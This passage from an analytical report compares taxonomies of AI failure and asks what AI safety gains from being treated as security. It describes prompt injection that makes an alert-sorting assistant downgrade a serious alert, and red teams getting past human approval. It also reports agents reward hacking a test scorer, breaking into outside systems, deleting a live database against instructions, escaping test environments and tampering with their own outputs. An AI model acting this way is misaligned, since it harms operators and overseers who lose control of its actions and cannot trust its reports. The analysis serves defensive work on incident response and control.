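- **Contamination of a session:** an adversary plants something early on that biases the agent's later reasoning.
- **Abuse of plugins and their protocols:** for example, a malicious server overrides the behavior of trusted ones.
- **Disclosure of capabilities:** the agent reveals how it works.

The first six involve an adversary or a component compromised by one. The seventh could happen without an adversary, but Microsoft includes it because the information helps attackers. Goal hijacking does not cover the CoinRun agent, because nobody hijacked that agent's goal.

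A change in evidence explains much of the shift. The first version relied on interviews, threat modeling and early experience, while the second draws on a year of red-team tests of working systems. Red teams are good at finding attacks, so a taxonomy updated from their results will mostly gain attacks. Microsoft could balance this by also collecting customers' reports of agents that failed without an attacker.

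Some of the findings still apply to accidents. The red team's most consistent success was getting around human approval, partly through *consent fatigue*, in which people who see too many requests stop reading them. Someone who approves everything will also approve an agent's mistakes. Microsoft recommends splitting compound actions into separate requests and describing each one based on the commands the agent will run, rather than the agent's own summary. Both measures would help whether the agent has made a mistake or been hijacked.

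### Cisco gives agents' own failures a heading

In December 2025, the network equipment company Cisco published the first version of a framework that it said would cover security and safety together (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025, *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*). Its layout is much like that of ATLAS, with 19 objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques, and it defines an objective as an attacker's goal.

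Safety in that version mostly means harmful content. Chang and colleagues list 25 categories of it, including hate speech, unauthorized medical advice and hallucination, and enter each as a subtechnique under a single objective. They acknowledge that harmful output doesn't always come from an attack, but they still classify a chatbot's invention of a court case under a heading for attackers' goals, even when nobody attacked the chatbot.

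They criticize ATLAS for leaving out harmful content, which is fair. Some of their other complaints are weaker. They give ATLAS a "No" for systems with several agents or tools, even though MITRE had added entries on agents that September, and they overstate how much ATLAS relies on documented attacks. Cisco sells AI security products, and its framework gets a "Yes" in every row of the same comparison.

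About nine months later, Cisco added what was missing. Cisco's *Evolving With Agentic Risk* announces a second version with an objective called Agentic Autonomy Failures, for agents that go wrong "without an identifiable external instruction". It contains three techniques:

- **Excessive agency:** the agent goes beyond its authority, for example by skipping an approval.
- **Goal drift:** the agent adds unauthorized work, substitutes another goal, or gradually ignores its limits.
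- **Reward hacking:** the agent games a measure of success or gets around a check on its work.

Cisco's example of excessive agency is a coding agent that deleted a live database in July 2025 despite repeated instructions to change nothing. Cisco classifies the Hugging Face break-in as reward hacking combined with excessive agency, citing the independent reviewers' finding that many of the agents recognized the activity was out of scope but kept looking for ways to influence the test's scorer.

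Under Cisco's rule, a case belongs under Goal Hijacking instead if a user, an attacker, a tool's output or a poisoned document introduced the new direction. The definition of a control incident makes much the same distinction, and both are equally hard to apply when investigators can't establish the cause. A third label for cases with an unknown cause would help.

The CoinRun agent's failure would probably count as goal drift, because the agent pursued a materially different objective without being told to. But the name is misleading, because the agent never switched objectives, so an engineer looking for the moment it drifted wouldn't find one.

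The code AITech-2.1 also changed meaning, from a jailbreak in the first version to excessive agency in the second. A company that combines old and new records without converting the codes will count attacks as accidents.

### Starting from the loss

STPA has no list of attacks or failures to choose from. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed it because accidents often happen even when every part works as specified. She treats safety as a control problem. A person or program gives commands to something, receives information back, and needs an accurate enough picture of the situation to give the right commands. The hospital robot that takes vital signs can illustrate the four steps that analysts follow.

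The analysts begin with *losses*, the outcomes that the hospital refuses to accept, such as a patient being harmed by the wrong treatment. They then identify *hazards*, states of the system that can lead to a loss. A medical record that contains another patient's readings is a hazard, even if a doctor notices the mistake in time. The analysts turn each hazard into a design rule, such as "the robot must not save a reading unless it has confirmed whose it is".

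Next, they draw the *control structure*, a diagram of who or what controls what. A nurse sends the robot to a patient, the robot's software commands its wheels and camera, and the software saves a reading to the record. Information comes back from the camera, the positioning system and the identity check. Drawing this can already reveal a problem, such as a nurse who sees only "task complete" and can't tell which patient the robot measured.

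The third step is to go through each command and ask how it could be unsafe. STPA has four standard possibilities:

| Possibility | Example for the robot |
|---|---|
| The controller doesn't give a command that the situation needs | The robot doesn't save a dangerously low reading |
| The controller gives a command that causes a hazard | The robot saves the reading to the wrong patient's record |
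| The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The robot saves the reading before the identity check is finished |
| The command stops too soon or lasts too long | The robot stops measuring before the reading has settled |

Finally, analysts work out how each unsafe command could happen. If the robot saves a reading to the wrong record, it may have learned in training to go to the bed by the door, a cleaner may have moved the beds, or the nurse may have chosen the wrong name from a list. A fraudster could also have moved the beds.

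STPA-Sec, the security version that Leveson developed with William Young, follows much the same steps but deliberately looks for causes of the last sort. It still begins with the losses rather than a list of possible attackers. The analysis therefore treats the fraudster and the cleaner as two routes to the same hazard, and the hospital can add the identity check without knowing which it will face.

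The method can also handle systems that are harmful only in combination. In the case of the two online shops whose pricing programs push each other's prices up, an analyst would start from an absurd price, look in the diagram for a controller that ought to prevent it, and find none.

STPA works less well inside a trained model. An engineer can tell an analyst that a thermostat's picture of the world is a temperature. It would have been harder to discover "go right" by inspecting the CoinRun agent, whose two main parts had learned different goals. STPA would prompt the analyst to ask what the agent was relying on, but answering that would still require testing the agent with the coin moved.

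### Security lists with an extra entry

Security organizations have mostly kept their lists of threats and added misbehavior to them. OWASP, the non-profit whose list of risks for language models overlaps heavily with ATLAS, has a separate top ten for applications built on agents. Most of its entries are familiar from security, such as goal hijacking, misuse of tools, and poisoning of an agent's memory. The tenth entry, Rogue Agents, covers agents that depart from their intended function or authorized scope. An attack may have started the departure, but the entry is about the agent's behavior afterward.

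This gives a security team that uses the list a reason to consider the problem and to limit and monitor its agents. But the entry contains little about causes. An agent that learned to cheat during training and one that a criminal corrupted could both count as rogue, even though the first needs retraining and the second needs the corruption removed.

Governments have taken a similar approach. On 1 May 2026, the US agency CISA (2026) announced joint guidance on AI agents with the National Security Agency and the national cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The healthcare technology magazine 1TechNation lists the risks in the guidance as a larger attack surface, "privilege creep" (agents that accumulate permissions), behavioral misalignment and obscure event records. Of these, only misalignment specifically concerns an agent acting against its operator's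 wishes, and the term doesn't distinguish a faulty reward from a goal that generalized badly.

The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), tells organizations to anticipate what could go wrong and how it would affect their operations. This is close to STPA's starting point, but the guidance doesn't include STPA's procedure. It also suggests considering whether a repetitive task needs an agent, or could be reduced or dropped. Not using an agent removes both the accidents it could cause and the attacks on it, but no catalogue of attacks would suggest that option.

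*AI Incident Response*, a set of NIST slides for its May 2026 workshop, sorts incidents into two categories, attacks on AI and misuse or malfunction. NIST may go further and write separate guidance for each. It set out its plans after the workshop in Internal Report 8621. According to MeriTalk, NIST would update SP 800-61, its main guide to incident response, with a Part A on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI. A Part B on misuse, malfunction and other harmful unintended actions is only a possibility.

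Part A is easier to write because the existing guide already covers most of it. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) treats an attack on an AI system as fitting the definition of an incident that responders already use. Part B would need new definitions, and probably new contacts for responders, such as the people who trained the model. NIST has set no deadline for either part.

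The plan also mentions a separate document on highly capable agents that take unintended actions in training and testing. That description matches the guidance on control incidents that NIST, CISA and the NSA published in October. If so, laboratories already have advice on agents that act without instructions. Part B, which would cover cases such as a malfunctioning hospital robot, has not yet been published.

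A category that combines misuse and malfunction is as mixed as Rogue Agents. A man who uses a chatbot to write threats has little in common with a chatbot that gets a drug dose wrong. McGregor's *AI Incident Database*, a set of slides for NIST, instead separates accidents, security incidents and misuse. McGregor notes that safeguards can turn misuse into a security incident, because the hosted model isn't supposed to serve the request. Two companies could therefore classify the same request differently because only one of them had a rule against it.

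### Three cases, classified three ways

The table applies one taxonomy of each design to Microsoft's chatbot Tay, the CoinRun agent and the Hugging Face break-in. Siva Kumar and colleagues classify Tay themselves, but the other entries are a matter of judgment. STPA has no fixed categories, so its column gives a hazard and some possible causes.

| Case | Siva Kumar and colleagues | STPA | OWASP's list for agents |
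|---|---|---|---|
| Tay | Poisoning (intentional) | **Hazard:** Tay posts what strangers taught it and nobody checks. **Causes:** a coordinated campaign, ordinary rudeness, requests to repeat a phrase | Memory poisoning, loosely |
| CoinRun agent | Distributional shift (unintentional) | **Hazard:** the agent passes the coin and finishes the level. **Cause:** going right always led to the coin in training | No good match; Rogue Agents is the nearest |
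| Hugging Face break-in | Reward hacking and side effects (unintentional) | **Hazard:** agents with hacking skills can reach outside systems. **Causes:** rewards for cheating, unsolved tasks, weak isolation, a decision to let the tests continue | Rogue Agents, with misuse of tools |

Tay illustrates the advantage of considering intention last, as STPA does. Siva Kumar and colleagues have to decide that the users were attackers before they can classify the case. In STPA, the hazard and the obvious precaution, checking posts before they appear, are the same whether or not the users were attackers.

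STPA has an obvious place for the staff's decisions in the Hugging Face case, while the other two taxonomies have no category for decisions by the people in charge. In STPA, the staff's advice on 27 June to let the test continue counts as a controller not giving a needed command. An analyst would then ask what information would have led the staff to advise differently.

However, the STPA entries were written with knowledge of the break-in. Beforehand, a team might have worried more about the agents damaging the test machines, and STPA can't guarantee that anyone thinks of the hazard that matters. A fairer trial would give analysts only the description of the test from before 8 July and check whether they identified the risk of agents escaping to look for answers.

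### What each design costs

The paired lists leave out the order of steps in an attack. ATLAS breaks the Tay attack into four steps, which Siva Kumar and colleagues' taxonomy reduces to a single example of poisoning. More is lost with the Hugging Face break-in, because "side effects" covers both a broken vase and an intrusion into another company. That label would not have helped Hugging Face's defenders during the intrusion.

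STPA takes a lot of work, and much of it has to start again for each system. Suppose the robot has 12 commands, and analysts consider each of the four possibilities in five situations, such as a night shift or a crowded ward. They have

12 × 4 × 5 = 240

questions to answer before they look for a single cause. Many will be quick, but someone who knows the ward has to go through them. A company with two hundred small AI tools won't do this for all of them, and would probably have to save it for those that can hurt someone.

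The results are also hard to compare. Two hospitals that analyze the same robot may choose different hazards and describe them in different words, whereas a technique number in ATLAS means the same thing everywhere. A language model flaw that affects hundreds of customers could appear in hundreds of analyses without anyone noticing that it is the same flaw. A shared list of hazards for each common type of system would help with this and save some of the effort.

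Adding an entry to a security list takes little effort, but the entry can be too vague to act on. Suppose a company records forty cases of rogue agents in a year. Its managers can't tell from that figure whether to restrict permissions, buy a different model or complain to the developer about the model's training. Cisco's three techniques are easier to act on because they at least distinguish an agent that broke its limits from one that cheated on its measure of success.

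All of these failures are hard to detect. ATT&CK's techniques often leave some trace that software can look for, such as a command or a login. Reward hacking may leave a record that looks like success, because the agent was pursuing a high score. Microsoft's red team encountered a related problem even with deliberate attacks. When an adversary proceeded in small steps, no single step looked abnormal, so defenders needed to analyze the whole session, which most of the systems couldn't do.

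Cisco has a language model read the agent's whole record and compare it with a long written definition of each failure. The definitions separate a brief lapse that the agent corrects by itself from one that continues toward harm, and a user stepping in to stop the agent doesn't count as self-correction. Restoring deleted data may clear the label for the outcome, but the breach of authority stays on the audit record. These rules are sensible, but Cisco gives no figures for how often the model applies them correctly. Classification would also be harder if an agent tampered with its own record, as some of OpenAI's agents did with their outputs.

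### Testing for violated objectives

A penetration test is an authorized attack on a system, and testers traditionally count it as a success if they steal data, gain permissions or take control of something. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) argues that this standard misses attacks that leave the computers untouched, and proposes security testing that also considers what the system is for.

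Their example is an assistant that helps a security team sort alerts. An adversary plants an instruction in a document that the assistant will later read. The assistant follows the instruction, downgrades a serious alert and doesn't pass the alert to a human analyst. The assistant has failed at its main job, although no one has stolen a password or broken into a server.

Allahbakhsh and colleagues would therefore count a penetration when four things are present:

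- an *operational objective*, an outcome that the system is supposed to preserve, such as accurate sorting of alerts;
- behavior, shaped by a learned model, that violates the objective;
- a feasible way for an adversary to bring that behavior about;
- a *threat model*, which states what the adversary knows and can do.

They want testers to set the objectives before the test begins, much as STPA begins with losses. They also accept a success rate as evidence, because a model may respond differently when given the same input again. If a planted instruction works in 15 of 100 attempts, the report should give that figure and the test conditions. They think even a moderate rate may matter for a system that can do serious harm.

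The definition still requires an adversary. Allahbakhsh and colleagues insist that a model's error isn't a penetration by itself, which keeps the term useful because otherwise every wrong answer would count as a successful attack. It also means that moving the hospital beds counts as penetrating the robot when a fraudster does it, but not when a cleaner moves them the same way.

But most of the preparation would be useful for both red-team exercises and accident tests. Once a hospital has written down that the robot must never save a reading to the wrong record, and has a way to detect when it does, it can use the rule and the detection method in either.

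## What does AI safety gain and lose when it is presented as a security problem?

The practical argument for presenting AI safety as a security problem is that people who worry about failures without an attacker can use money, staff and procedures that already exist. For example, a hospital that has written down what its robot must never do still has to find someone to test it. The hospital may already pay a firm to attack its computers, but it probably has no budget for testing where the robot goes when beds are moved.

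Presenting AI safety as a security problem has drawbacks, because security departments have their own views about what counts as a failure, whom to protect and what to keep secret.

### What security departments already have

US federal agencies have chief information security officers, who coordinate through a council. In October 2026 the acting federal chief information security officer, Michael Duffy, announced that the council had formed a working group on AI security governance and was preparing its second governmentwide exercise for these officers, according to MeriTalk's *Federal CISO*. Duffy said he wouldn't wait for a catastrophe before changing how the government works. AI safety researchers often call for acting before a catastrophe too, but Duffy already had a council that could take on the work.

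Cybersecurity also has a large stock of written procedures. Ee and colleagues point out that NIST's catalogue of security controls has about 1,000 entries in 20 families, while frontier AI had nothing similar in 2023. They compared two cybersecurity frameworks, one listing what an organization must do and one listing when to do it, with the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies had made that July. They found that the commitments could be improved with better governance, a pre-release review that depends on the results of a risk assessment, and monitoring and incident response after release.

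All of those would help with accidents. Ee and colleagues describe their threat-based approach, the one ATLAS represents, as "exclusively focused on adversarial actors", and they found the gaps without using it. AI safety may therefore have more to gain from how security teams organize their work than from their lists of attacks.

Security researchers also have a useful habit of testing a defense before much depends on it. They would count a broken guardrail as a failure even if the jailbroken model's instructions for building a bomb were naive and impractical. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) discusses critics who see little point in studying jailbreaks when the instructions are that poor. Counting these jailbreaks as failures lets developers learn how weak a guardrail is before the model behind it can do serious harm, though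 it may have seemed overcautious in 2024.

People who think only about safety can overlook attackers. Makers of medical devices already had to manage safety risks, but the US Food and Drug Administration still issued guidance in 2014 to make sure they considered cybersecurity, and Congress made this a legal requirement in 2022. Qi and colleagues searched a technical report on Meta's Llama models and found "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, never in reference to the security of AI. These examples support naming both subjects, but not calling everything security, which could lead people to overlook safety.

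*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) recommends red teams that look for both safety and security failures, and staff that include safety engineers and social scientists as well as security experts. That is sensible, but a manager who can afford only security experts still has to decide which kinds of failure they will look for.

### Has the label changed what agencies test or buy?

An agency can start calling AI failures "incidents" without testing or buying anything differently. The change in vocabulary is easy to see at CISA. Its 2024 exercise on AI incidents, which involved more than 50 experts, concentrated on events that jeopardized the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its information, SecurityWeek reported. By October 2026, CISA had put its name to guidance about agents that nobody had attacked.

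There is some evidence that testing is changing too. The NIST center that evaluates AI models has published a post called "Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations", listed on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* page. Cheating on a test is specification gaming and needs no adversary, but an evaluator concerned only with security still has a reason to study it. If an agent finds the answers online, its score is a poor measure of how well it can break into a network.

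In-Q-Tel counts both accidents and attacks as AI incidents, and it offers practice in responding to them. Brennen's slides advertise a 60-minute role-play exercise about a fictional AI system in a high-stakes setting. An official who took part might learn to respond to an accident without first having to call it an attack.

There is less evidence about purchasing. NIST says its center has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, to support the evaluation of AI during procurement. The agreement could let evaluators influence purchases, but it doesn't show that a bad result has ever stopped one. ExecutiveGov reports that participants in NIST's May 2026 workshop wanted stronger contract terms on incident notices and vendors' responsibilities, but so far this is only a recommendation.

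### What the October 2026 guidance shows

The guidance on control incidents is the best evidence that security agencies can address failures that involve no attacker, because its definition of a control incident excludes anything an adversary directed. According to ExecutiveGov, the NIST center that studied cheating agents helped develop the guidance.

Much of the advice is ordinary security practice, with the AI agent treated as the potential threat. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists measures such as giving agents as little access as possible, keeping them away from the logs, and planting *canaries*, decoys that raise an alarm when an agent goes where it shouldn't. The agencies want developers to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in the setup.

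But the agencies evidently wrote some of the advice specifically for AI agents, since it would make little sense for a human intruder. They advise investigators to keep the model's weights and its intermediate versions from training, and to have models from a different family check their findings. They also advise developers to avoid retraining an agent in a way that makes its bad behavior harder to detect.

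NIST, NSA and CISA also want senior leaders to be satisfied that the risk is acceptable before a training run or test begins, and outside auditors to assess the controls, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. This could have mattered at OpenAI in June, when the staff on call advised letting a test continue.

The evidence is limited, though. The agencies published the practices after several companies had reported agents escaping from test environments, and an escaped agent that steals passwords looks a lot like the intruders these agencies already pursue. A hospital robot that goes to the wrong bed is further from their existing work. MeriTalk notes that a technically secure system can still cause harm through wrong outputs or unsafe decisions, but NIST has only a possible plan for guidance on those.

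The practices are also voluntary, and it is too early to know whether developers will follow them. National Law Review expects the practices to become a benchmark for reasonable conduct and the new definitions to influence contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. That could give them some force even without a new law. The Vanguard USA mentions a Senate bill that would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours. If Congress defines those incidents narrowly, a supplier might have to report a stolen password but not an agent that made unauthorized payments.

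Outsiders have reason to want disclosure deadlines. According to TechRadar, OpenAI told Australia about a breach 84 days after it happened, and Google took about four months to confirm one involving its Gemini model. The guidance does call for developers to notify anyone whose systems an agent compromised, including third parties that weren't its final target.

### Average harm and the worst case

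Safety and security engineers may prefer different designs even when they agree about the facts. Safety engineers often choose the design with the lowest average harm in ordinary use, while security engineers choose the one that limits the worst harm an adversary can cause. Qi and colleagues explain that this makes security evaluation closer to yes-or-no, because one successful attack can discredit a whole defense.

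Suppose a hospital's chatbot gives dangerous advice in 100 of every million ordinary conversations. One filter cuts this to 10, but anyone who knows a simple trick can get past it. Another cuts it only to 60, but nobody has yet found a way past it. A security reviewer might reject the first filter as broken, even though it prevents 90 accidents per million conversations and the second prevents 40. The hospital should probably use both.

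Qi and colleagues cite a 2019 study of image classifiers in which a defense that attackers had already beaten still helped considerably with ordinary distortions. They warn that an organization preoccupied with strong adversaries may neglect such easy measures, and that one too focused on accidents may overlook what a determined attacker could do.

Funders can divide research in the same way. The National Science Foundation's program on safe learning systems explicitly excluded work on securing them against adversaries, while DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, paid for defenses against attacks through its GARD program. A researcher who presents a study of misgeneralized goals as security may therefore gain one possible funder and lose another. Qi and colleagues don't compare the two budgets, so their examples show that the money is separate but not that accidents get less of it. The evidence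 of neglect is better at Microsoft, which incorporated the attacks in its 2019 taxonomy into its security processes but apparently not the accidents.

Calling a failure an attack can also shift blame from the developer to the users. Qi and colleagues suggest that a US company that released a model with no guardrails could be liable for the harm it did. If the company followed good practice and users got around the guardrails, a court might find that the users had broken the causal link between the company and the harm. Developers therefore have a legal reason to prefer the word "attack". When Microsoft described what happened to Tay as a "coordinated attack", it focused attention on the users, but critics could say that Microsoft should never have let strangers teach a chatbot in public.

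### The public, the state and foreign rivals

Many harms to the public pose no threat to the state. A program that wrongly refuses disability benefits can ruin thousands of lives without becoming a national security concern. Raunak and Cihon include malfunction in their proposal for NIST, but suggest it could focus on harm to national security and public safety. The benefits program might not qualify if officials read "public safety" narrowly.

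A related criticism is that security agencies want to use AI as well as guard against it. When the UK's institute announced closer work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory in 2025, AI Now, a research institute often critical of the AI industry, took this as a sign that the government was turning toward frontier AI for defense. It argued that these models introduce cyber vulnerabilities and could themselves threaten national security. If that is right, a policy that treats AI mainly as an enemy's weapon may overlook the danger of the government's own reliance on it.

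According to Qi and colleagues, Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer known for her criticism of military AI, would treat alignment, systems safety and security as distinct concepts. The distinction is useful for a military buyer because a security certificate wouldn't show whether a targeting system is reliable enough to use near civilians. The system could be well protected against hackers and do exactly what its operators intended, and still be too unreliable for that use.

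Presenting AI safety as a security problem can also lead to secrecy. Qi and colleagues report that, in work on nuclear weapons, the US often found it easier to share safety techniques with other countries than security techniques, because information about security could expose weaknesses in its own systems. Similarly, an AI developer might share a warning about a misgeneralized goal if it regards the problem as a safety fault, but withhold it if it regards the problem as a vulnerability.

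Language adds to the difficulty, because Chinese and Russian each use one word (*anquan* and *bezopasnost*) for both safety and security. Negotiators who agree to cooperate on "AI safety" may later discover that one side meant only accidents while the other also meant spying. The October guidance counters secrecy somewhat by recommending publishing details of incidents, where appropriate, as early as feasible.

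Presenting AI safety as a security problem can also lead investigators to suspect foreign rivals first. NIST's center has the task of looking for backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior in adversaries' AI systems. Suppose a Chinese model writes insecure code whenever a prompt mentions a certain city. Someone may have planted this behavior, or the training data may have contained bad code from a company in that city. An evaluator who would call the behavior a bug in an American model should need more evidence before calling it a backdoor in a Chinese one.

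### Did the safety institutes change with their names?

The UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. In the government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, technology secretary Peter Kyle promised that the institute's work "won't change". Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. But the announcement also gave the institute a new criminal misuse team, working with the Home Office, and ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech.

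Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that other programs in his department were dealing with bias. The government had therefore moved work on bias elsewhere rather than abandoning it. Kyle also wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious people. This addition matters because the announcement's examples were all of people misusing AI, for instance to develop weapons, carry out cyberattacks or commit fraud.

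The US AI Safety Institute nearly kept "safety" in its name when it was renamed in 2025. In late May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that an early draft of the announcement left its responsibilities largely unchanged. A few days later, it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick complained that others had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, but he also promised that American AI would meet national security standards.

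The department gave the center six tasks. Three concern foreign AI systems, foreign influence or foreign regulation. The center's own evaluations are to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. None of the tasks mentions accidents or systems that pursue unintended goals.

Observers disagreed about how much the renaming of the US AI Safety Institute mattered. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Chris MacKenzie of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the continuation of the institute's "core mission". In *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability toward speed and global competition.

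The center's later work gives each of them some support. In line with its new tasks, it evaluated the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2. But it also studied agents that cheat, helped write the guidance on control incidents, and held three workshops in 2025 on monitoring AI systems after deployment. The workshop report, NIST (2026), records repeated calls for guidance on field studies and incident monitoring, both of which can reveal accidents as well as attacks.

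In 2026 the center changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. NIST's page lists the same six tasks, with few changes besides "SI" replacing "AI", so this renaming probably made little difference. The British and American bodies have also continued to cooperate, including on a joint exercise.

On this evidence, the US center has kept working on failures that involve no adversary, even though its official tasks don't mention them. A future director could therefore drop this work without changing the remit. A list of publications can't show what the center would have done under its old name, because it leaves out studies the center decided not to start. Comparing staff numbers and budgets for each subject before and after the change would be a better test.

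### Can MITRE carry the concern?

MITRE looks well placed to bring safety concerns into security agencies, because it has worked with them for decades and has experience of both attacks and assurance. But it depends on those agencies for almost all of its income, so it can pursue a concern only as far as some sponsor will fund the work.

In April 2025 MITRE announced that it would lay off 442 of its roughly 8,000 staff, or over 5 percent. JoJack (2025), in *NoVa govcon firm Mitre to lay off 442 employees*, links the layoffs to more than $28 million in contracts that the Trump administration had canceled, and Virginia Business' *Government Contractors* (2025) puts the number of contracts at 11. The cancellations may be only part of the explanation, because $28 million is only a little more than 1 percent of the $2.4 billion that MITRE's six centers received in fiscal 2024.

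Mark Peters, MITRE's chief executive, said in Nextgov's *Industry layoffs mount as cancelled contracts and DOGE efforts take hold* (2025) that some of the layoffs involved consulting that MITRE had drifted into, and that it was already returning to its research centers and to "hard engineering". The cuts sped up that return. It isn't clear whether AI assurance counts as engineering or consulting. Testing a robot is engineering, but helping an agency plan who will answer for the robot's mistakes could look like consulting to someone looking for savings.

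MITRE nearly lost a much better-known program that month. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) gives every publicly known software flaw a number, so that people can be sure they mean the same one. The program's contract with the Department of Homeland Security was about to expire. Yosry Barsoum, a MITRE vice president, warned of damage to national vulnerability databases, security tools, incident response and critical infrastructure, and MITRE said it would add no new entries after 16 April, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025).

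CISA reversed course at the last minute and extended the $57.8 million contract by 11 months, to March 2026, as The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE* reports. Barsoum thanked the cybersecurity community and industry for their "overwhelming support". By then, other organizations were preparing to replace the program, according to CyberScoop's *CISA reverses course, extends MITRE CVE contract*. In January 2026, the program's board heard that funding would not abruptly end again in March.

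The episode supports using the security label in one respect. Thousands of companies had built CVE numbers into their products, so many people noticed when the program was in danger. An assurance process that a few agencies have tried would have far fewer defenders. But even CVE came within a day of stopping, so MITRE can't promise that any catalogue will last, and a safety concern that depends on one contract with one agency could disappear if that contract ends.

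MITRE's position has since improved in some ways. MITRE says NIST has paid it to run AI centers that will draw on its AI laboratory and on ATLAS, ATT&CK and Caldera. Peters said the centers would advance reliable, secure and trustworthy AI "to ensure America's technological and marketplace dominance". NIST reports that its acting director described the aim as removing barriers to American AI innovation. One of the centers is for manufacturing productivity. MITRE can still study reliability under such an agreement, since manufacturers need machines that work, but it would have a harder time recommending that they not use AI at all.

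The company is also planning for less office space. It has proposed putting the unbuilt offices at its Virginia headquarters into two towers instead of five buildings and using some of the land for housing, according to FFXnow. FFXnow links this to a "precarious" market for federal contracts, but many employers have cut back on offices for other reasons.

Public candor is harder to measure than funding. An FFRDC may publish and speak at public events, often after a review of what it can release. For example, Turri (2026) presented the slides *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* at NIST's workshop on behalf of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, another FFRDC. The slides carry a notice of approval for public release and a statement that the Department of War, as the administration now calls the Defense Department, funded the work.

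Such a notice doesn't mean that anyone removed criticism, and Turri wrote about how to document AI failures. But outsiders can't see what a reviewer held back or what a cautious author left out, so MITRE's silence about a particular agency's AI system is weak evidence that the system works well.

### Loss of control as an emergency

AI safety could also borrow from emergency planning, which can prepare for a flood without identifying an attacker. Somani and colleagues, in a RAND report on loss of control, want governments to prepare this way for AI systems that human oversight fails to contain.

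They found that companies' safety frameworks had no consistent approach to escalation and no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They also found that detection relied mostly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little outside checking, and that a model may behave differently in a test than in use. They thought ordinary cybersecurity measures such as firewalls were essential but might not be enough, and that containment could fail if an AI system gained control of significant resources before anyone noticed.

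Somani and colleagues therefore recommend agreed criteria for detecting a loss of control, regular drills, and protection for whistleblowers at AI companies. They also want governments to consider mandatory reporting. The October 2026 guidance has since officially defined a control incident and recommended drills and severity scores, but it leaves AI-specific reporting voluntary.

Emergency planning avoids some of the drawbacks of treating AI safety as a security problem. It doesn't require a foreign suspect, and it is meant to protect the public. It would also give responders a reason to act before they knew whether an agent had received a hidden instruction or had gone wrong by itself.

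The security framing suits sudden, large failures better than slow ones. A robot that puts one patient's readings in another's record every few weeks would never cross a national emergency threshold, and neither would a benefits program that wrongly turns people away one at a time.
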